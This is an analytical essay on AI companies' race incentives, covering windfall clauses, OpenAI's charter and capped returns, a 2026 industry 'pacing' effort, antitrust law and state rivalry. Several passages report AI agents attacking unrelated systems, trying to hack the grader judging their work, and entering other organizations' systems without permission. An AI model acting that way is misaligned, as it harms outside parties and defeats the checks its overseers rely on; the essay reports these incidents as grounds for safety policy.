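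Anthropic's founders have bound themselves to a few such rules, including the one that ends their special share when too few of them remain. These rules protect shareholders and the company's mission, but they give OpenAI and SpaceXAI no say over what Anthropic does with its technology and no claim on its earnings.

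## Agreements to share the winnings with rivals

Abundance would ease competition between AI companies only if each company were sure, while still deciding how fast to go, that it would get a large share of the gains even if it lost. The companies would also need to agree to share before anyone knows who will win, while each still has a reason to do so.

A promise to share the winnings slows the race more if the money goes to the loser than if it goes to the public. Suppose two companies compete for 1,000, and each has promised to give away 40 percent if it wins. In the simple contest, each company spends a quarter of the difference between winning and losing, which would be 250 without the promise. If the 400 goes to the public, the winner keeps 600 and the loser gets nothing, so each spends 150. If the 400 goes to the loser, the difference shrinks to 200 and each spends 50. The winner would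 have to give the public 80 percent to slow the race that much.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits would pay the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if these ever become enormous. It suggested counting yearly profits as a windfall once they reach 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The threshold is a share of world output instead of a sum in dollars because a profit that looks huge today might look modest in a much richer world.

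Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. A company with profits of 2 percent of world output would owe:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209 percent of world output

This is about 10 percent of its profits.

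World output is now more than $100 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed about $100 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit would have to grow more than thirtyfold from its pace in the first half of 2026 to reach that threshold. Even if in ten years Anthropic earned the $156 billion a year that might justify its listing price, it would owe at most about half a billion dollars.

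Two companies could use the same schedule to pay each other. The next table shows the case where one makes all the profit and pays the other what the schedule requires. All figures except those in the third column are percentages of world output.

| Winner's profit | Payment to the loser | Payment as a share of the winner's profit | Difference between winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.98 |
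| 2 | 0.209 | 10% | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 18% | 6.38 |
| 20 | 6.81 | 34% | 6.38 |
| 40 | 16.81 | 42% | 6.38 |

The two companies split every dollar above 10 percent of world output equally, so more growth doesn't make winning more attractive, whereas it does under a fixed guarantee of 40 percent.

The schedule reaches that point far too late, since 6.38 percent of world output is more than $6 trillion a year. But two companies could agree to split all yearly profits above $50 billion equally. Winning would then earn a company at most $50 billion a year more than losing, no matter how rich the world became. However, each company would keep only half of what it earned above that level, and one that did little work could still share in its rival's profits.

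A promise like this is cheapest to make when a windfall seems unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted for the delay and the low odds, the promise cost about $650 million when the company made it, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. For a company with a 20 percent chance of owing the same payments starting in ten years, the same method gives a cost of about $340 billion.

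### Which companies would sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the windfall clause to the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Each company has a level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The company with the most capability left wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

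The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad it would be for a company if its rival won, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 percent.

The clause's effect depends on how much the companies value the money they donate. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of its prize, and a donated dollar is worth v dollars to either company, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ(1 − v)). The table applies this formula to the same example, where the leader's payoff would be 1 if it kept the whole prize without any risk.

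| Share of the prize donated | Value to the companies of a donated dollar | Probability of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 80 cents | 28% | 0.65 |
| About 65% | 80 cents | 0 | 0.87 |
| 50% | Nothing | 60% | 0.20 |

In the last row, the companies care only about their own profits. The clause halves both what the leader can win and what it would lose in a disaster, so the leader is no more careful than before and has no reason to sign. If the winner instead paid half of its prize to its rival, each company would get the same whether it won or lost, and even these companies would choose full safety.

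Bova and colleagues are optimistic because they consider many cases in which companies do value the donations. In their main example, with two companies, the probability of disaster without a clause averages about 23 percent. Both companies would rather donate the whole prize and remove the danger, as long as a donated dollar is worth at least about 60 cents to them. They become more willing to sign when there are more competitors or the race is closer, because the race is then more dangerous and they have less to lose by signing.

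This might describe a company owned by a charity, or one whose founders plan to give away most of their wealth. It does not describe ordinary shareholders well, because they would see the donations as a loss.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if all competitors join, so that no company is bound alone. This would also let any one of them block it. They call the clause highly credible because they find that companies seldom want to leave the agreement when they learn who is ahead. But their result covers only the period before someone wins. Once the winner has its profits and the danger has passed, it would be better off keeping everything.

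In 2021, Bova and colleagues still described the clause as a proposal, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted one since. The nearest equivalents at the two leading companies are the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the Anthropic founders' pledges to donate most of their shares. Both would fund good causes rather than rivals.

### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

OpenAI once had what amounted to a windfall clause. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the limit when it restructured in October 2025 and gave its investors ordinary shares.

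The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received shares. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor (2026), wrote that the change opened the way to "significant resources". Whether the public gained depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the limits on all the investors' returns would have added up to $2 trillion, and the foundation now owns a quarter of the shares. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, the foundation has $250 billion, whereas under the old rules it might have had nothing. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the foundation has $2.5 trillion instead of $8 trillion. The public is therefore better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse off in the abundant future for which OpenAI designed the limit.

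OpenAI dropped the limit on investors' profits before it had to pay anything under it, as one might expect. Investors stood to lose little from the limit while enormous profits seemed far-fetched, but they stood to lose more as those profits became plausible.

OpenAI's promise to share its excess profits was also easier to change because it was made to the public, which had no direct say. If OpenAI had promised the profits to Google in a contract, it would have needed Google's consent to change the terms, and Google would have asked to be well paid for it. The public had to rely on state officials to negotiate on its behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The most important, in its view, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about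 safety and security. But the foundation that is supposed to protect the mission isn't very independent of the company. According to another critical website, *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's other early commitment, in its 2018 charter, dealt directly with competitors. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

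This promise could have calmed a race if other companies had believed it, because a careful leader that expects its closest pursuer to stop has more time for testing. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were value-aligned and how close they were. It named no rival that could hold it to the promise, and it asked for no share of the winnings in return. That may have been acceptable to a nonprofit in 2018, but a company that wants investors to value it at $1.25 trillion would find it very hard to give its work to a competitor for nothing.

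OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions only periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported the omission as one of the main differences from the charter. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as the guide to its work, although the charter was still on its website later that month. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped relying on the promise without openly withdrawing it.

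OpenAI's recent statements also make competition sound more desirable. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. These points are reasonable, but they are also reasons not to help whoever is ahead.

### Five conditions for cooperation

A year after the charter came out, three OpenAI researchers asked more generally when AI companies would hold back together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. If a company thinks its rival will do so with probability p, it should do the same when:

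p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose a company gets 10 if both it and its rival are responsible, 0 if only it is, 8 if only its rival is, and 4 if neither is. It should then be responsible if the chance that its rival will be is above two-thirds. If the payoff when both are responsible rises to 16, the threshold falls to one-third. But if the payoff when only the rival is responsible also rises by 6, to 14, the threshold returns to two-thirds. Multiplying all four original payoffs by a thousand also leaves it at two-thirds. Abundance makes cooperation easier only if it adds more to the rewards of cooperating than to the rewards of cheating.

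Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favor cooperation. They hold to very different degrees in late 2026.

1. High trust means that each company expects the others to cooperate. There is little of it among the leading American developers, as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests.

2. Shared upside means that companies gain a lot when they all cooperate. This probably holds, since the market has grown enough for OpenAI to lose its lead among businesses and still sell far more than before. A serious accident could put that growth at risk for everyone.

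3. Low exposure means that a company loses little if it is careful and its rivals aren't. This condition looks weak, because customers can move billions of dollars to a better model and the developers have to pay for their computing power regardless.

4. Low advantage means that a company gains little by cheating on careful rivals. Askell and colleagues expect this to fail when the front-runners are close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI are. It would fail badly if AI-assisted research could make a short lead permanent.

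5. Shared downside means that everyone does badly if nobody cooperates. A catastrophe would certainly satisfy this, but companies disagree about how likely one is. Askell and colleagues warn that a company that underestimates the danger will be quicker to cheat, and that this makes its more cautious rivals less willing to trust it.

Askell and colleagues also think that some companies focus too much on relative gains and see their interests as more opposed than they are. Correcting these mistakes could help without changing any payoffs. Drexler similarly hoped that rivals would behave differently once they understood how much there was to share. But correcting mistakes wouldn't help with the third and fourth conditions if companies are right about what they would lose by falling behind.

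Payments between companies could help with those two. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation can be better for the group but worse for one member, and that it becomes more likely if the others can compensate that member. Suppose a race would leave the leading company with 70 and the trailing one with 10, while cooperation would give them 60 and 50. The leader would refuse to cooperate, but if the trailing company paid it 20, they would end up with 80 and 30, and both would do better than in a race.

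### Contracts, shares and mergers

Companies can use courts to enforce such deals. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a promise to donate profits would be binding under American law. Shareholders might complain that the directors had given away their money, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually made him more than $5.3 billion, but this doesn't show they were excessive when Facebook granted them.

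Directors could find an exchange of promises with a rival easier to defend than a donation, because their company would get something of similar value in return. Such a contract could cover much larger sums than a donation, even when enormous profits seem likely.

Enforcement might still fail when it mattered most. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company with windfall profits would be powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest making the company pay its opponent's legal fees and giving the opponent access to any AI that would be an advantage in court. A company could also avoid showing a profit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer can lead the market and owe nothing under a clause based on profits.

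Shares avoid much of this trouble, because their owner doesn't have to wait for a payment or prove that the company made a profit. Suppose Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and OpenAI $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's shareholders could exchange 10 percent of their company for 16 percent of OpenAI, since each stake is worth $200 billion. If OpenAI then won everything, Anthropic's original shareholders would have 16 percent of the winner. If Anthropic won, they would have 90 percent. For the original shareholders of both companies, the difference between winning and losing would fall from 100 to 74 percent of the total, so the companies would have about a quarter less reason to race.

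That is a modest effect for a $400 billion deal. In Tan's model, players wait as long as they should only if the share is close to half, and a larger secure share also helps in Gan's. Shareholders could also sell the stakes they received and would then be as keen on a race as before, so the deal would have to bar them from selling for some years. Google's stake in Anthropic already works like one side of such an exchange.

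A full merger would end the race between the two companies. At these values, Anthropic's shareholders would own about 62 percent of the combined company and OpenAI's about 38 percent, and neither group would gain from having its own researchers finish first. The shares don't have to be equal, so a merger could suit companies with different chances of winning. It would also compensate OpenAI's investors if the company stopped competing, which the charter never did.

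The founders would probably be harder to satisfy than the investors, because only one group can control a merged company. When Musk combined xAI with SpaceX, he joined an AI developer to a rocket company he already ran, so he didn't have to give up control to a competitor. People who fear a concentration of power would also have good reason to object to a merger between rivals.

A smaller developer can also sell itself to a rival once it has fallen behind, roughly as Inflection did with Microsoft in 2024. If a company can expect a good price for its people and technology, it has less to fear from losing. But the buyer sets that price after it knows who is ahead, when the seller may be desperate. A company that wanted real security would have to agree on the price in advance.

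Even if competition authorities allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to merge, the new company would still have to race Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, unless those rivals also owned part of it.

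## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of four frontier AI developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down together, although no frontier developer is known to have promised its rivals a share of its gains from AI. Such a slowdown, called pacing, is meant to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If the prospect of abundance makes rivals more willing to settle, these four leaders should have been good candidates, since few people expect more from AI than those who run the companies building it.

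### Amodei's plan

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive set out his plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, as he called it, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, then tried to hack the "grader" that was judging their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

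He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it was, but not to stop training models. His plan has three steps, each of which commits different people to different things.

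| Step | Who has to act | What they would have to do | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, alone if necessary | Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has also committed to them |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democracies, with government help | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked" progress | An accord on controls and audits, but no limit on speed |
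| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Agree on whatever they can verify | US steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was to host evaluators. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could report that Anthropic was cutting corners but couldn't make it slow down. Still, pacing would be hard to sustain without them because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, it can depend on how quickly rivals notice cheating.

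Amodei opened the essay by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This claim can be true only of the developers' positions relative to each other. If every company delays its next model by six months, none loses customers to the others, but they all wait six months longer for revenue from that model.

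Even relative positions depend on how the limit works. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, company B's scores 90, and each would improve by 20 points a year without a limit. If neither company may improve by more than 10 points a year, A stays 10 points ahead. If the limit applies only to models above 100, B reaches 100 in six months, when A is at 105, so A's lead has halved. So two companies that sincerely want to slow down could still disagree about the rules.

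### Nine hours of agreement

The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied publicly to Amodei that day. Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost".

They had been under pressure from inside the industry. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left AI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI had also just published a call for mandatory national safety requirements. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own, Huamani reports.

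Amodei and Altman disagreed about what they could do without the government. Amodei wanted it to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but didn't think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start work. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) includes both remarks because they had become evidence in court within a week.

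### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Donald Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy. He also asked why the companies' leaders would want rules that, if strongly enforced, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration wanted American developers to stay ahead of China's, and most Republicans took the same position.

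On September 29, however, Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

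1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

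The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Several had new reasons to take the first layer seriously. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

Nothing in these four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race. The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead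 of regulating them.

The lack of penalties matters even for the parts of the accord that could do some good. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up. An AI auditor can report a failure to the board, but the accord provides no regulator to turn to if the board does nothing.

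Amodei seems to have reached a similar view of voluntary measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic and described the accord as advocating similar steps for the whole industry. But he now wanted a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and to pace the frontier more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. By December the companies had agreed to let people check their work, but a common speed limit was still only a proposal.

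### Four subscribers go to court

On September 18, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in federal court in California. They argue that the four rivals made an illegal deal, largely on September 12, to slow down, and that the deal makes paid subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all other American subscribers.

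To illustrate the alleged loss, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $30 a month to its user, and competition adds $1 to that monthly value every month. After a year, the subscription would be worth $42 a month. If the companies agree to improve at half the speed, it would be worth $36 at the same price, and the user would lose $39 of value over the 12 months. With 50 million subscribers, the loss would be about $2 billion, and American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses.

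According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), *Buist v. Anthropic* rests on the companies' own public statements, which are both the case's attraction and its main weakness. Companies may legally behave alike, and even copy each other, as long as each decides for itself, so the plaintiffs have to show that the leaders agreed. A court could read four friendly statements in one day as acceptance of an offer or as four people's opinions on public policy. It would also be hard to prove that subscribers lost anything if the companies kept releasing better models at the usual rate.

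The plaintiffs don't oppose a slowdown itself. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private deals. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that as of October 3 the court had not certified a class, meaning it had not yet allowed the four plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other subscribers.

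### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. Two bakers who agree to bake half as many loaves push up the price of bread, just as they would by agreeing on a higher price. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

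An agreement to improve products more slowly closely resembles a limit on output, since AI companies compete largely by making better models. In a loosely similar case in 1969, the Justice Department accused America's big carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution-control equipment, and they settled. The government objected, even without any agreement on car prices, because each company no longer had to fear that a rival would cut pollution first.

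Good intentions may not do much to protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defense, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and exceptions are up to Congress. An AI company would be making much the same argument if it defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

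Rivals can still cooperate on safety in many ways. If a model finds a new way to escape from its test environment, its developer can probably warn the others, and together they can design a test for it. They can also set technical standards and lobby for a law that slows everyone down. Any company can also slow down by itself. But companies get into legal trouble if they promise each other, for example, that nobody will release a better model before June.

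### Whether to grant an exemption

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term meant that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Republican senator Josh Hawley had already told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

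The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that the law is strictest on the kind of agreement that would actually slow the race. A company that fears triple damages may also avoid cooperation that is legal. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) conceded this but still opposed an exemption.

Most of the Chamber's experts agreed with that conclusion. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Others thought Congress would write a bad exemption, or one that technology would soon make obsolete. An exemption would also be hard to keep within limits. Executives who are allowed to discuss when to release their models can learn a lot about each other's costs and plans, and could use that information to keep prices up.

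The most common view among these experts was that the agencies should give guidance instead. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. The experts disagreed about how far such guidance should go. One feared that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for weaker competition, they would soon have to consider every other worthy cause.

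Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for the sort of conversation Amodei described in September, but it's much less likely to be enough for a shared limit on the pace of AI development. A business review letter states only what the Justice Department itself plans to do, so ChatGPT subscribers could still sue. The more clearly an agreement slows development, the worse it looks under antitrust law.

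A speed limit set by law, as Amodei proposed in November, would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. It would also bind developers that never signed an agreement, and elected officials would choose the speed. But it would need the support of Congress and the president, who had shown little interest in September.

### A new model to answer OpenAI's

A week after the essay, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, three people told Reuters (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the model soon accounted for about 13 percent of business spending on AI on Ramp's platform, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Investors considering Anthropic's coming listing were asking whether the company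 could stay ahead.

Anthropic declined to comment. It released Claude Opus 5.5 before the end of September, within hours of OpenAI releasing two new models, though this may not have been the model the three people meant.

A company that is pacing itself should choose its release date based on when the model will be safe enough, but Anthropic was also considering what OpenAI had just done. Calling this hypocrisy would still be too simple. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, and one of the sources said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of its decision. Releasing a finished model also adds less danger than training a much more capable one, if the company has tested it properly.

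The sources said Anthropic had reasons both to hurry and to save money. Rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive, so the company was discussing how to balance spending on new models against profitability. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $61 today, and at 8 percent it's worth $46. Some investors weren't worried about Astra at all, since large companies take a long time to change suppliers. They expected the lead to keep moving between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, which would make any one launch less important but would also mean that companies always had another launch to respond to.

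### Alarm, advantage or relief

Critics have offered explanations other than fear of AI. One is that the leading company wanted to stop the race while it was ahead. Karpf points out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be reconciled, and that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself.

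This explains Amodei's essay better than it explains the replies. Altman and Musk had no obvious reason to help Anthropic stay in front. OpenAI had just released a very successful model, so it might have liked to freeze the race then, but SpaceXAI was well behind. All four companies could gain, though, if the new rules kept out everyone else. If embedded evaluators and audits cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July, but half the sales of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Cheap open-weight models were arguably a bigger threat to the leading companies than those companies were to each other, and rules written for the frontier could make such models harder to release.

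The other explanation is that the companies wanted to spend less for a while. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, notes that spending billions on the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. As in the simple contest, rivals can save money without hurting their chances only if they all cut back together.

But Amodei's plan would have brought little financial relief. He said training should continue, and Anthropic had already signed computing contracts that it mostly couldn't cancel. If the companies had mainly wanted to save money, they would probably have asked for a limit on the size of training runs, which cost the most. They might have hoped to reach such a limit later.

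There is decent evidence that the leaders' alarm was sincere. Earlier in 2026 Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his mind after a series of incidents in which models broke into other people's systems. He also invited outsiders into Anthropic without waiting for its rivals, shortly before a stock market listing in which bad news could have cost the company a great deal. The leaders also took some legal risk by speaking up, as the lawsuit soon showed.

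None of this rules out the other motives. A person can be frightened of AI and also notice that a slowdown would suit their company, and the business interest makes it much easier to act on the fear. Interest rates rose and a strong new competitor appeared in the same summer as the incidents, so the timing fits all three explanations. A costly decision to slow down alone would be better evidence of alarm. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, but on the pace of development the company had so far asked for a rule that would slow its competitors too. A sincerely worried company would do the same if it thought slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

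### Shared danger and shared gain

Whatever the companies' private motives, Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down were about danger. Hopes of abundance can't easily explain why the companies acted in September, because he had held those hopes for years, whereas the evidence that AI could get out of control had changed. His hopes also gave him a reason to hurry. He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

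The plan also includes none of the bargaining that the abundance argument predicts. In Drexler's model, rivals hold back because a fair share of a huge total is good enough. Nobody said in September that second place would be good enough, and none of the three steps gives the loser of the race anything. Amodei reassured companies that they wouldn't have to give up commercial advantage, which suggests he expected them to refuse otherwise.

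The expectation of abundance may still have influenced the attempt indirectly, since a leader who expects abundance has more to lose in an accident. The episode is consistent with that part of Drexler's argument but can't confirm it, because a leader who expected only modest profits from AI would also want to prevent swarms of agents from taking over the internet.

It is just as hard to tell from the episode whether the companies could keep an agreement to slow down, because they never made one. New releases in September don't prove that nothing changed, because models take months to finish and outsiders can't see how fast companies are developing the next ones. The law also discouraged the most useful offer any of the companies could have made, which was to slow down in return for a share of a rival's profits. Such a proposal would have given the subscribers' lawyers a far stronger case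 than the one they filed.

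## How the incentives of states differ

States and companies face different obstacles to sharing abundance, and five differences matter most. For example, if the United States offered China a share of its gains from AI in return for a slower race, ChatGPT subscribers could not sue under antitrust law to stop the deal, but no court could make the United States pay.

| | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
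| What losing means | A sale, a merger or a smaller business | Possibly the loss of security or independence |
| Whose welfare counts | Shareholders, who can spread their risks | Citizens, at least in principle |
| How gains arrive | Profit on the company's own sales | Taxes, citizens' incomes and cheaper services |
| Who enforces promises | Courts, but not if the promise illegally restrains competition | The parties themselves |
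| How long decision-makers stay | Founders may stay for decades, but shareholders can leave in a day | A few years in many democracies, sometimes for life elsewhere |

### What the loser has left

When a company loses a race, its engineers can take jobs with the winner, most of its investors own other shares, and its owners may find a buyer for what remains. Most of a country's citizens have to stay. If a rival becomes able to disarm or control their country, they could lose their independence with no buyer able to compensate them.

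Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that this would happen over AI today, partly because leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might risk a preventive war if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

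A state can lose more than a company's shareholders, who can ignore any damage beyond the value of their shares. This should make a state less willing than a company to start a fight. But it also makes a state more afraid of falling behind, and that fear may lead it to race even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

### Citizens and taxes

Further wealth should matter less and less to a state's citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that rising incomes seem to make war less likely and lead societies to spend more on safety. Most people will pay a larger share of their wealth to avoid a catastrophe as they get richer.

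A government shares this caution only if its citizens have some influence over it. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials willing to obey them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator with a loyal automated army could do without most of these people. So the technology that makes citizens rich could also reduce their influence over the government.

States also receive the gains from AI in more ways than companies do. Suppose AI services create a gain of $1,000 billion a year. The winning developer keeps $100 billion as profit, and customers keep the other $900 billion, split equally between countries A and B. If the developer and its owners are in country A, that country gains $550 billion and country B gains $450 billion. The country that loses the race therefore gains $100 billion less than the winner, while the losing developer makes no profit at all.

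A government can collect part of the gains from AI through taxes, without any promise from the winning developer. The American federal government taxes company profits at 21 percent, so it could collect up to $21 billion if the winner made $100 billion in profit, whether the winner was Anthropic or OpenAI. A government with no frontier developer can tax sales of foreign AI services, the profits of local businesses that use them, and the wages of those businesses' workers, so it is almost guaranteed a share.

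That share isn't completely safe. Companies can move profits to countries with low taxes, and the leading country could stop its developers from selling their best models abroad. Citizens may also see little of the money. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if wages become a much smaller part of income, most of the gains will go to owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute them.

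A tax on profits may also do little to reduce competition between the companies that pay it. In the simple contest, two companies competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. A 21 percent tax cuts the prize to 79. If the companies can deduct their spending from taxable profit, each dollar they spend also costs them only 79 cents, so both still spend 25.

### Promises without a court

Governments can openly agree to limit production, as the members of the oil cartel OPEC do, but they have trouble making each other comply. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both countries have accepted its authority, and enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

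Rival states have kept some agreements. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) cites American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These agreements relied on terms the parties could check. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could start by telling each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their unreleased models are. This would build some of the trust they need for inspections.

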